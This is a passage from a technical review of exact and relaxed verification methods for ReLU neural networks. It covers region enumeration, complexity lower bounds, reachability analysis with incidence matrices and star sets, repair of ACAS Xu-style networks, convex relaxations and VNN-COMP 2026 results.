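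The epidemic results are weak evidence about ten-dimensional problems in general. The networks have three layers of only 8 neurons each, and the ten-input one has just 107 regions. With ten inputs and 8 first-layer neurons, V is constant along at least two directions. If the resting state were in the middle of the domain, V would therefore be zero at other points near it. V can be positive elsewhere in this problem only because infection levels are never negative, which puts the resting state at a corner of the domain.

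Hyperlyve's guarantee is also narrower than Yarbrough and colleagues suggest when they describe the whole domain as certified. The test shows that V falls while the system is inside the domain, but not that the system stays there. In one of their examples,

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₁x₂ and ẋ₂ = −x₂,

where the dots denote rates of change, and the domain is the square from −10 to 10. Starting from (9, 10), x₁ rises at a rate of 81 and leaves the square almost at once. This particular system does eventually return to rest, but a check restricted to the square can't prove it. The check supports convergence only from starting points where V is below its minimum on the edge of the square, since a falling V then keeps the system inside.

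Two numerical shortcuts weaken the proof further. The program skips a box extending 10⁻⁶ in each direction from the resting state, so it doesn't verify the last stage of the approach to that state. It also discards any region too thin to contain a ball of a small minimum radius. V has its own slope in such a region, and the program never tests whether V falls there.

### The worst case

Region-based verification has a simple guarantee on its running time when the number of inputs and the depth are fixed. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, build the regions one layer at a time instead of crossing facets. Within each region of the earlier layers, the next layer's folds are at most m hyperplanes, which form at most about mᵈ cells. The algorithm lists those cells and keeps the ones that overlap the region.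 The number of regions therefore grows by a factor of at most about mᵈ per layer, and the total running time is

m^(ℓd) · poly(N)

for ℓ hidden layers, where N is the size of the network's description and poly(N) stands for a polynomial in N. (The paper writes n^((ℓ−1)d), because it uses n for the width and counts the output layer in ℓ.) Once the regions are known, LPs can decide whether every input in one polyhedron produces an output in another. This includes robustness when the allowed inputs form a box.

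In small cases, the guaranteed bound is far above the actual amount of computation. For four inputs and two layers of 16 neurons, the bound is 16⁸, or about 4.3 billion, compared with 42,243 regions. The layer-by-layer algorithm may test up to 2,517² ≈ 6.3 million cells in the second layer, many of which lie outside the region being divided. The facet search needs only 1.35 million LPs because it tests 32 inequalities in each region that exists.

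Under standard assumptions, no verification algorithm can be fast on every network. Froese and colleagues show that deciding whether a network's output is positive for at least one input is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer. This is the opposite of proving that the output is never positive. Their proof starts from the problem of finding a clique with one node of each colour in a graph whose nodes have k colours. A clique is a set of nodes that are all connected to each other. They turn the graph into a network with k inputs, each a number that represents the node chosen for one colour. These numbers come from a set in which no two pairs have the same sum, so the sum of two inputs can identify an edge of the graph.

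The network's largest output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the clique exists and at least 1 lower if it doesn't. For a triangle with three colours, the largest output is 6 if the triangle exists and at most 5 if it doesn't. After subtracting 5, the output is positive for some input exactly when the triangle exists.

The number of inputs d in this construction equals the clique size k, so the result is stronger than NP-hardness. NP-hardness alone would allow a running time such as 2ᵈ · N³, which could be practical for a large network with ten inputs. But the clique problem is W[1]-hard, so it has no algorithm with running time F(k) times a fixed polynomial unless the complexity classes FPT and W[1] are equal, and most researchers believe they are not. The same limit applies to verification, so if the classes differ, the power of N must grow with the number of inputs.

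Depth makes the problem harder in a similar way. With ℓ hidden layers, verification is hard for the class W[ℓ], and these classes are believed to grow strictly larger as ℓ increases. With no limit on depth, deciding whether the output is ever positive is NP-hard even for a network with a single input variable. Every region of such a network is an interval with at most 2 facets, so the difficulty comes entirely from the number of intervals.

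### Lower bounds after the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Froese and colleagues also conclude that listing all the regions is essentially optimal. For a fixed depth, the exponent of N in an algorithm's running time cannot grow more slowly than in proportion to d. For a fixed number of inputs, it cannot grow more slowly than in proportion to the number of layers. Both results assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes time exponential in the number of variables.

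OpenAI refuted this hypothesis with a new algorithm in late October 2026, almost two months after the date on the paper. For a formula with q variables, the exponent of the algorithm's running time is proportional to q log log q/√(log q), which grows slightly more slowly than q. The claim that listing regions is essentially optimal relied on the hypothesis, so it is no longer supported.

That doesn't make the claim false. Lance Fortnow makes this point about such results in general in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The new algorithm also doesn't provide a faster verifier. It solves 3-SAT, and Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new for problems such as Travelling Salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

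The NP-hardness and W[1]-hardness results don't depend on the hypothesis. After the refutation, Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, derives new lower bounds from the assumption that FPT and W[1] differ. For verification, this assumption implies only that the exponent of N must grow with d, not how fast. It doesn't exclude a running time of about N^√d, which for 100 inputs would mean N¹⁰ instead of N¹⁰⁰.

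A stronger assumption would restore the lost bound. Molter describes Szeider's hypothesis that, in graphs whose nodes form a k by k grid, finding a clique with one node from each row takes essentially as long as trying all kᵏ choices. This implies that the exponent in the running time for finding cliques of size k in general graphs grows in proportion to k. The network built by Froese and colleagues has one input for each node of the clique, so the exponent for verification would again grow in proportion to d.

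In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which the new algorithms don't contradict. It implies that colouring a graph of s nodes with three colours, so that connected nodes differ, takes longer than 2^(s^(1−ε)) for every fixed ε > 0. They show that many earlier lower bounds still hold under this hypothesis, with slightly smaller exponents.

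Their paper doesn't cover verification, but a standard construction extends the argument to it. This construction splits the s nodes into k groups and makes a new graph with one node for each valid colouring of a group, which gives at most 3^(s/k) nodes per group. It connects two of these nodes if they belong to different groups and their colourings are compatible. A clique with one node from each group gives a valid colouring of the original graph, and the construction by Froese and colleagues turns the search for such a clique into a verification problem with k inputs.

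Suppose that a verifier ran in time 2^(dᶜ) · N^(d^(1−ε)) for some fixed c and ε. If we chose k = s^δ with δ below both 1 and 1/c, the exponent of the total running time would grow no faster than s raised to a fixed power below 1, which would contradict the Satisfiability Hypothesis. So if the hypothesis is true, no verifier can reduce the exponent of N to, for example, d^0.99, unless the factor that depends only on d grows faster than 2^(dᶜ) for every fixed c.

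## Verifying a network by pushing polytopes through its layers

An exact verifier can also work layer by layer. It starts with a polytope of inputs, such as a box, and computes every output the network produces on it. Researchers call this reachability analysis, and the set of outputs is the reachable set. The network is safe if the reachable set contains none of the outputs the property forbids.

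Each hidden layer takes four steps:

1. Apply the layer's weights and biases to the polytope, which gives a polytope of pre-activations.
2. Find the smallest and largest value of each neuron's pre-activation over this polytope.
3. If a neuron's values are all positive, leave that coordinate alone. If they are all negative, set it to zero.
4. If a neuron takes both signs, cut the polytope in two where its pre-activation is zero, then apply step 3 to each half.

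After the last layer, the verifier compares each final polytope with the unsafe outputs.

Suppose again that the four-neuron network accepts an input when its output exceeds 1/4, and that it should reject every input with x and y between −0.1 and 0.4. The first layer maps the corners of this square to the pre-activations (−0.1, −0.1, −1.2), (0.4, −0.1, −0.7), (0.4, 0.4, −0.2) and (−0.1, 0.4, −0.7). The third coordinate is always negative, so the third neuron doesn't cut the square. The first neuron cuts it along x = 0, and the second cuts both halves along y = 0. The last neuron cuts only the piece where x and y are both positive. The output is 0 on four of the five final pieces, but on the fifth it reaches 0.3 at (0.4, 0.4), so the network fails the check.

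The five pieces are the parts of regions 0000, 1000, 0100, 1100 and 1101 that lie in the square. In general, the method produces exactly one final piece for each region that overlaps the input set, so unlike a walk through the regions, it doesn't need a list of regions already visited.

Like the region walk of Vincent and Schwager, layer-by-layer analysis can stop at the first unsafe output if it works depth first, taking one piece to the output before returning to the others. This order also saves memory, because most of the pieces are never stored at the same time.

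### The facet-vertex incidence matrix

Steps 2 and 4 are easy or hard depending on how the program stores a polytope. In *Reachability analysis of deep ReLU neural networks using facet-vertex incidence*, Yang, Johnson and colleagues (2021) store each polytope as a list of corners and a facet-vertex incidence matrix. The matrix has one row per facet and one column per corner, with a 1 where the corner lies on the facet and a 0 elsewhere.

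The piece of the example where x and y run from 0 to 0.4 has the corners A = (0, 0), B = (0.4, 0), C = (0.4, 0.4) and D = (0, 0.4). Its table is:

| Facet | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bottom | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| right | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| top | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last neuron cuts this square along x + y = 1/2. Its pre-activation is −0.5 at A, −0.1 at B, 0.3 at C and −0.1 at D, so the line separates C from the other three corners.

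The next step is to find the edges that the line crosses. Two corners form an edge if no third corner lies on every facet that the two share. B and C share the right facet, which contains no other corner, so BC is an edge. CD is an edge for the same reason. A and C have opposite signs too, but they share no facet, so they do not form an edge.

Each crossed edge gets a new corner. Along BC the pre-activation rises from −0.1 to 0.3, so it is zero a quarter of the way up, at P = (0.4, 0.1). The new corner on CD is Q = (0.1, 0.4). P inherits the right facet from its edge, and Q inherits the top. Both also lie on the cut, which becomes a new row:

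| Facet | A | B | C | D | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bottom | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| right | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| top | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| cut | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each half keeps the old corners on its side, together with P and Q, and drops any old facet with no corner strictly on that side. When the neuron is on, the half is the triangle CPQ, with the right, top and cut facets. When it is off, the half is the pentagon ABPQD, with all five facets. The number of rows therefore always equals the piece's facet count, including walls of the input box, and the program never has to test an inequality for redundancy.

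Step 2 needs no LPs either, because the program only has to compare the pre-activations at the corners.

A linear map changes the corners' coordinates but not the table, even when it flattens the polytope. For example, all three first-layer neurons are off on the part of region 0000 inside the square, so the first layer maps that whole piece to a single point. The table still describes the original piece of input space, which has 4 corners and 4 facets.

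The program can also keep each corner's original input next to its current coordinates, to trace unsafe outputs back to inputs. In the example, cutting the triangle CPQ again where the output equals 1/4 leaves the triangle with corners (0.35, 0.4), (0.4, 0.35) and (0.4, 0.4). Its points, except those on the edge where the output is exactly 1/4, are exactly the inputs in the square that the network wrongly accepts.

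### The number of corners

Pushing polytopes through a network's layers is difficult because they can have so many corners. A d-dimensional box has 2ᵈ corners, and the average region of a wide layer has about as many. One cut can also add far more corners than facets. For example, a five-dimensional cube has 10 facets and 32 corners, but if a hyperplane cuts it through the centre at right angles to a long diagonal, each half has 11 facets and 46 corners.

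The relevant dimension is the number of inputs that vary, because a linear map cannot raise a polytope's dimension. An ACAS Xu network has layers of 50 neurons, but its five inputs give a starting box with only 32 corners. With 20 inputs, the box would have about a million corners.

Image classifiers are still within reach if only a few values vary. Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks*, changed one pixel of a colour photograph. A pixel has three colour channels, so the input set was a three-dimensional box. For one image, the exact analysis took:

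| Largest change per channel | Final sets | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 42,931 | 48.7 |
| 0.06 | 766,849 | 765.5 |
| 0.10 | 2,722,864 | 2,930.1 |

From the first row to the last, the box's volume grows 125-fold and the number of sets grows 63-fold. With only three inputs, the number of corners is manageable, and the limiting factor is instead the number of regions.

These runs used a face lattice, which stores a polytope's faces of every dimension and records which faces contain which others. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) had introduced the approach for simpler networks. A tetrahedron's lattice has 15 faces: 4 corners, 6 edges, 4 triangles and the tetrahedron itself. To make a cut, the program finds the edges whose ends have opposite signs, then uses the containment records to find every larger face that the cut crosses. Each crossed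 face produces a new face one dimension lower. A plane that separates one corner of the tetrahedron from the other three crosses 3 edges, 3 triangles and the tetrahedron itself, so it creates 3 corners, 3 edges and a triangle.

The lattice lists the edges explicitly, whereas an algorithm using the incidence matrix has to find them by comparing columns. The lattice takes more memory, however, because a d-dimensional cube has 3ᵈ faces, or 59,049 in ten dimensions, compared with 1,024 corners.

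Yang and colleagues also offer a shortcut that ranks the neurons by their influence on the output. When a neuron cuts a set in two, the shortcut keeps both halves only if the neuron is among the top few. Otherwise it keeps only the half with more corners. Keeping both halves for just the top 1% of neurons reduces the analysis in the last row of the table to 143 sets and 5.2 seconds. The shortcut can find counterexamples but cannot prove safety, since it ignores some of the inputs.

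### Inequalities, corners and star sets

A program can also store a polytope as a list of inequalities. A cut then adds one inequality to each half. But when a layer maps the polytope to fewer dimensions or switches a neuron off, the result is a projection, which can have far more facets than the original. For example, a 19-dimensional simplex has 20 facets, but one of its ten-dimensional projections is a cross polytope with 1,024.

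A star set avoids computing the shadow. It describes each point v of the set by hidden variables α₁, …, αₖ:

v = c + α₁u₁ + … + αₖuₖ, where Pα ≤ q.

The vector c is the centre, the vectors uᵢ are directions, and the inequalities Pα ≤ q restrict the hidden variables α. A layer's linear map changes only c and the uᵢ, and a cut adds one inequality on α. Finding a neuron's range takes two LPs, one for the minimum and one for the maximum.

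| Operation | Inequalities | Corners with incidence matrix | Star set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply a linear map | potentially very costly | multiply every corner | multiply the centre and directions |
| Cut the set | add one inequality | find crossed edges, add corners | add one inequality |
| Find a neuron's range | two LPs | compare all corners | two LPs |
| Store a d-dimensional cube | 2d inequalities | 2ᵈ corners | 2d inequalities and a linear map |

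If the hidden variables are the network's inputs, a final star set is a region's list of inequalities together with its linear formula. The list is usually longer than necessary. For region 1101 in the example, it contains four inequalities from the square and three from the cuts, but the region is a triangle, so four of the seven are redundant. They do not affect the answer, but every later LP includes them unless the program solves extra LPs to remove them.

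Corners therefore work better for sets with a few input dimensions, and star sets for those with many. In tests on 100 photographs with one altered pixel, Yang and colleagues' program finished every image within an hour for changes of up to 0.15 per channel. NNV, an exact star-set program, finished only at 0.01 and ran out of its 128 GB of memory at 0.05. A three-dimensional input set is close to ideal for corners, so the result is weak evidence of how the programs compare when many pixels change.

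The number of pieces remains a problem in all three formats. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) represents the pieces as a single hybrid zonotope, which includes variables that can take only two values. Such a variable can record whether a neuron is on or off, so a hybrid zonotope can represent a non-convex set without a list of its parts. But checking whether it contains an unsafe output is an optimisation problem that still involves combinations of these two-valued variables, and solving it can take exponential time.

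### Results on the aircraft networks

The ACAS Xu networks have been the standard test for exact methods. The slides *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* report that the first published runs, in 2017, took from seconds to days and left some cases unsolved. In 2020, six programs submitted results for 186 ACAS Xu problems in a verification competition. *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) argued that exact set propagation had become practical for piecewise linear networks.

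*Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks* (Zago, Camponogara and Antonelo, 2023) tests a method that stores corners without an incidence matrix. The property requires the "clear of conflict" score not to exceed 1,500 for a distant, slow intruder. With a limit of 24 hours per network, the method reported that the property holds for 43 of the 45 networks and timed out on the other two. ExactReach, which stores inequalities, finished none. Reluplex, the program from the 2017 study, originally verified 41 but finished none within 24 hours on Zago and colleagues' computer.

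Without the matrix, the method must recompute the edges for every set. For each pair of corners, it solves an optimisation problem to test whether their midpoint is a weighted average of corners that leaves out at least one of the two. The starting box has 32 corners, so there are 496 pairs to test.

Zago and colleagues also tried merging all the pieces into one larger convex set after each layer, which normally makes an analysis faster but less precise. By the third layer, the merged set had 313,286 corners, which gave about 49 billion pairs of corners to test. The unmerged version had 149 sets with 2,502 corners in total and ran faster.

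However, the published algorithm for the unmerged version is not exact. It looks for new corners only on the original polytope's edges, and adds one more point if all the layer's pre-activations can be zero at once. This misses corners where only some of the folds meet. In the square from −0.1 to 0.4, the lines x = 0 and y = 0 meet at (0, 0), which is not on an edge of the square, and the third neuron's pre-activation there is −1. The algorithm therefore omits (0, 0) and replaces the piece ABCD with the triangle BCD, which loses half the area and any unsafe outputs in that half. If the program follows the published algorithm, its 43 positive results are not proofs, and its corner counts are too low. Making the cuts one at a time, as in the incidence-matrix example, avoids the error because each new edge is available for the next cut.

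In *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021) timed the incidence-matrix approach on HorizontalCAS, a related set of 45 networks with five inputs and 300 neurons each. They found that 11 of the networks violated at least one of three safety properties. The exact analysis needed to repair one of these 11 took between 3.4 and 56.8 seconds and about 5 GB of memory.

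These properties cover a single decision by the network, but a collision depends on a series of decisions, each of which changes the aircraft's position and so the network's next input. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analyses this closed loop and finds it unsafe. A network can therefore pass every check on single decisions and still be part of an unsafe system.

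### Repairing a faulty network

Exact reachability gives the complete set of unsafe inputs, and Yang and colleagues use it to retrain the network:

1. Compute the polytopes of unsafe inputs.
2. Take their corners as new training examples.
3. Label each example with the nearest safe output, moved slightly past the boundary.
4. Retrain on the old and new examples together.
5. Repeat until no unsafe inputs remain and the accuracy is high enough.

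In the four-neuron network, the new examples are the corners of the small unsafe triangle. Changing the last neuron's constant from −0.5 to −0.56 would fix the fault by lowering the largest output on the square to 0.24. But it would also lower the output by 0.06 wherever the neuron stays on, including far outside the square, so the loop has to check accuracy as well as safety.

Yang and colleagues argue that the corners are enough because the worst violation occurs at one of them. This holds when one inequality defines the unsafe outputs but can fail when there are several, and the HorizontalCAS properties have four. Suppose outputs a and b are unsafe when both are positive, and one piece of the reachable set is the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Both ends are on the boundary of the unsafe set, while the midpoint is 0.5 inside it. Training on the ends alone could miss the worst violation.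 This does not affect the final guarantee, because the loop stops only after an exact check of the whole input set, but nothing ensures that the loop will stop.

It did stop in all the reported experiments. The 11 HorizontalCAS networks became safe, and their accuracy changed by between −0.31 and +2.25 percentage points. Nine of the repairs took less than a minute, and the slowest took 18 minutes.

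The second test was a simulated rocket lander, whose controller has nine inputs and five layers of 20 neurons. The controller learns by trial and error, so there are no labels to correct. Instead, Yang and colleagues started new practice landings from the corners of the unsafe sets and penalised unsafe actions. They repaired three controllers five times each, and all 15 attempts succeeded within six rounds. The average reward changed by between −16.5% and +8.8%. Fixing one property sometimes broke the other, so they had to check both in every round. Some inputs have no natural limits, so the analysis used the range of states seen during training, and the guarantee holds only within that range.

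For the lander, a quick approximate check before each layer discarded pieces already certain to be safe. This made the reachability analysis 4.7 times faster on average and cut peak memory by about 65%. On HorizontalCAS, where the exact analysis was already short, the check made little difference.

In a later dissertation, *Reachability Analysis and Repair of Deep Neural Networks in Autonomous Systems*, Yang (2022) trains the network directly on the distance between its unsafe outputs and the safe set, and adds a version of the method that changes the network as little as possible. *Safety Verification and Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, by Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, presents Veritex, a tool that combines the incidence matrix, face lattices and repair.

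In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) aim to compute a repair instead of retraining until one appears. Their network has two sets of weights, one that determines which neurons are on and another that computes the values. Changing only the second set leaves every linear region in place. If the changes are confined to one layer, the output at each corner of a region is a linear function of the new weights. An LP solver can therefore search for weights that make the output safe at every corner of every region in the input set. With such weights, the network is safe on the whole input set if the safe outputs form a convex set, because the network is linear on each region.

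This repair needs a list of all those corners, so it has the same limit as the incidence matrix. Yang and colleagues report that, for networks the size of HorizontalCAS, it works only on two-dimensional sets of inputs. It also produces a network with an unusual structure. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that keeps the original architecture but still takes the input polytope as a list of corners.

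## Facets of the relaxed polytopes used by faster verifiers

Most verifiers replace each neuron's possible input-output pairs with a larger, simpler set and try to prove the property for that set, rather than walking through regions or computing exact reachable sets. This relaxed set is a polytope that contains every input-output pair a neuron or layer can produce and some that it can't, whereas a linear region is a polytope that contains only inputs. The relaxed polytope's facets are the constraints that the verifier has to handle.

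The network is safe if the relaxed set contains no unsafe output, but finding an unsafe output there doesn't prove the network unsafe, because the relaxed set can include outputs the network can't produce.

### The triangle relaxation

Suppose a neuron has output h, and its pre-activation z lies between l and u for all the inputs in question. Only an undecided neuron, with l < 0 < u, needs a relaxation, because any other neuron is always on or always off.

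The graph of h = max(0, z) then consists of two line segments, from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and from (0, 0) to (u, u). The smallest convex set that contains both is the triangle with these three corners. Its sides are its facets:

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z  and  h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The third facet lies on the line through (l, 0) and (u, u). For l = −1 and u = 2, it gives the constraint h ≤ 2(z + 1)/3. At z = 0 the neuron outputs 0, but the triangle allows any value up to 2/3, the largest error in this case.

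Errors like this can prevent a proof. For example, a network could have one input x between −1 and 2 and two neurons, with pre-activations x and x − 1 and outputs h₁ and h₂. The network's output, h₁ − 2h₂, is 0 up to x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1 and falls back to 0 at x = 2, so it never exceeds 1.2. An LP with a triangle for each neuron can't prove this bound, because at x = 1 it allows h₁ = 4/3 and h₂ = 0, which gives an output of 4/3.

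In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used more than 22 CPU-years to solve triangle-relaxation LPs exactly. They concluded that the large class of methods using the triangle relaxation or a weaker one faces an inherent barrier to tight verification.

### Bound propagation

Bound propagation is faster than an LP because it keeps only one upper and one lower line for each neuron. It works backwards from the network's output, replacing each neuron's output with one of its two lines, until only the network's inputs remain.

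In the example, the upper line for the first neuron is h₁ ≤ 2(x + 1)/3. If the lower line for the second is h₂ ≥ 0, the output is at most 2(x + 1)/3, which reaches 2 at x = 2, a looser bound than the LP's 4/3. But h₂ ≥ α(x − 1) is also a valid lower line for any α between 0 and 1. With α = 1/3, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 4/3 everywhere, the same as the LP's. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent on a graphics processor.

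### One neuron with many facets

The triangle uses only z and ignores the inputs that produced it. For x and y between 0 and 1, the larger of the two is

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y).

Here z = x − y lies between −1 and 1, so the triangle gives ReLU(x − y) ≤ (x − y + 1)/2. At (1, 1) this allows an output of 3/2, although the true maximum is 1. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) prove in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that for every finite ReLU network that computes max(x, y), the triangle relaxation gives inexact bounds on some box of inputs.

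The error can be much larger when a neuron has many inputs. In *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018) consider a neuron that adds up an even number d of inputs, each between −γ and γ. If half the inputs are at γ and half at −γ, the sum and the output are both 0, but the triangle allows an output of γd/2.

Taking the convex hull of the neuron's output together with all its inputs fixes this problem. At a corner of the input box, this hull allows only the true output, because a corner is not an average of other points in the box. For max(x, y), the hull gives ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, so the network's output is at most 1.

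For x and y between 0 and 1, the last neuron of the four-neuron network computes h = ReLU(x + y − 1/2). The triangle has a single upper facet, h ≤ 3(x + y)/4, which the exact hull replaces with two:

h ≤ x + y/2  and  h ≤ x/2 + y.

At (1, 0) the true output is 1/2. The triangle allows 3/4, and the second of these facets brings the limit down to 1/2.

Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, give the exact hull for any ReLU neuron over a box. Geometrically, if the neuron's fold misses the box's corners, their formula has one upper facet for each edge of the box that the fold crosses. In the example, the line x + y = 1/2 crosses two edges of the square. If the neuron is undecided and all d of its weights are nonzero, the number of upper inequalities lies between d and ⌈d/2⌉ · C(d, ⌈d/2⌉), where ⌈d/2⌉ means d/2 rounded up:

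| Inputs to the neuron | Fewest | Most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,260 |
| 20 | 20 | 1,847,560 |

The same neuron contributes at most one facet to any region of the input space.

### Finding a violated facet

The verifier can add these facets to the LP as needed. It can solve the LP with just the triangles, look for a facet whose inequality the solution violates, add that inequality and solve again.

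To see how the search works, rescale each of the neuron's inputs to run from 0 to 1, and reverse those with negative weights so that all the weights wᵢ are positive. Every upper facet then has the form

h ≤ t₁w₁x₁ + … + t_d w_d x_d,

where each tᵢ is between 0 and 1 and the terms tᵢwᵢ add up to u, the neuron's largest pre-activation. The facet that matters most at a given point is the one with the smallest right-hand side. To find it, set tᵢ = 1 for the input with the smallest value of xᵢ, then for the next smallest, and so on. The last input needed to bring the total to u gets a fraction, and the rest get 0. This takes little more than a sort, and a cleverer version takes time proportional to d.

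Suppose the LP returns x = 1, y = 0 and h = 3/4 for the last neuron of the four-neuron network. Both weights are 1 and u = 3/2. The smaller input is y, so its t is 1, and the t for x is the remaining 1/2. The resulting facet is h ≤ x/2 + y. The solution violates it because h is 3/4 and x/2 + y is only 1/2.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues used these facets both in LPs and in bound propagation. They tested them on the correctly classified images among the first 1,000 in the MNIST test set. The results for two networks, with 6 layers of 100 neurons and 9 layers of 200, were:

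| Method | 6 × 100: images verified | Seconds per image | 9 × 200: images verified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound propagation | 160 | 0.7 | 259 | 5.6 |
| Bound propagation with new facets | 279 | 8.7 | 392 | 57.2 |
| Triangle LP | 201 | 50.5 | 307 | 2,824.7 |
| Triangle LP with new facets | 429 | 136.7 | 528 | 3,450.7 |

On the larger network, bound propagation with well-chosen facets verified more images than the triangle LP in about a fiftieth of the time. But an attack program found no counterexamples for 842 images on the smaller network and 911 on the larger one, and many of these images, which may be robust, remained unproved.

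Anderson and colleagues had earlier derived a version of these facets for exact solvers that use a binary variable for each neuron. Adding violated facets for a few rounds sped up some verification problems by orders of magnitude. *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks* (Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues, 2021) divides a neuron's inputs into groups. One group per input gives the exact hull, and fewer groups give a smaller but looser relaxation.

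### Several neurons at once

Even exact hulls for single neurons ignore the connections between neurons. In the network with output h₁ − 2h₂, each neuron has only one input, so its exact hull is the triangle and the bound stays at 4/3. The joint hull of x, h₁ and h₂ is a tetrahedron with corners (−1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1). One of its facets is

h₁ ≤ (x + 1 + h₂)/2,

which, together with h₂ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≥ x − 1, limits the output to 1. The tetrahedron has 4 facets, while the two triangles together impose 6 constraints, so a tighter relaxation doesn't always have more facets.

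The amount of computation grows quickly with the size of the group. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) describes the direct method. It divides a group of k neurons into 2ᵏ cases according to which neurons are on, finds the corners of the polytope in each case, and computes the inequalities that define the convex hull of all the corners. This is intractable for a whole layer because the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

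Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021), in *PRIMA*, use overlapping groups of typically three to five neurons:

1. Enclose each group's pre-activations in a polytope with 3ᵏ − 1 inequalities, which is 26 for three neurons and 242 for five.
2. Split this polytope wherever a pre-activation is zero, so that every neuron is linear on each piece.
3. Combine the pieces into a convex set of inputs and outputs, using lower-dimensional hull problems and a fast approximation.
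4. Add the inequalities from all the groups to one LP.

The approximation in step 3 takes polynomial time and may leave the set slightly too large, but never too small. On ReLU networks, PRIMA verified up to 14% more images than earlier methods.

Baader and colleagues show that multi-neuron relaxations can be exact for every continuous piecewise linear function of one variable, provided one chooses a suitable network with a single hidden layer. They prove no such result for functions of several variables. (They count the exact hull over all of a neuron's inputs as a multi-neuron relaxation, so their negative result about max(x, y) doesn't apply to it.)

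The choice of network matters even with one variable. For x between −1 and 1, let the first layer compute a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), and let the rest of the network compute

(a + b) − 2ReLU(a − b) − 2ReLU(b − a).

This equals −|x|, so it is never positive. But the first layer can output (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the hull of its outputs also contains their average, (1/2, 1/2), where the expression equals 1. A verifier that passes only this hull to the next layer can't prove any upper bound below 1, even if it treats each layer exactly.

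### Branch and bound

Splitting the problem at x = 0 makes the bound exact, because on each half either a or b is zero and the false average disappears.

Branch and bound applies this idea repeatedly. It computes a quick bound, and if that isn't enough for a proof, it splits the problem into two subproblems, one with an undecided neuron on and one with it off. Each subproblem has fewer undecided neurons and usually a tighter bound. The method discards each subproblem once it is proved and splits the others again. It is complete for ReLU networks because a subproblem with no undecided neurons is linear, though the number of subproblems can grow exponentially.

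In the network with output h₁ − 2h₂, splitting on the second neuron is enough to prove that the output never exceeds 1.2. If that neuron is off, x is at most 1 and h₂ = 0, so the output is h₁, and the first neuron's triangle gives h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 ≤ 1. If it is on, the first neuron is on too, and the output is 2 − x, which is also at most 1. The network has three regions between −1 and 2, but the proof needs only two subproblems, because the one with the second neuron off covers two regions.

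The leading verifiers avoid listing regions or their facets. A split adds the inequality z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0 without testing whether it is redundant. A graphics processor can handle thousands of subproblems at once because bound propagation is mostly matrix multiplication. α,β-CROWN also includes the split inequalities in its bound propagation and adds further constraints to tighten the bounds.

### The 2026 competition

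Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 programs. The main track had 3,373 problems in 24 sets. The best program on each set received 100 points, so the highest possible total was 2,400. Selected results were:

| Program | Place | Score | Counterexamples found | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
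| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 2,344.0 | 1,182 | 1,982 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 2,278.6 | 1,161 | 1,947 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,813.6 | 1,093 | 1,586 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1,725.5 | 998 | 1,639 |
| NNV | 5 | 1,149.5 | 963 | 1,028 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 665.3 | 1,007 | 544 |
| nnenum | 11 | 489.3 | 695 | 683 |

Ladner and colleagues conclude that, as in the previous year, the best programs combine bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Vibecheck was new in 2026, and its developers built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

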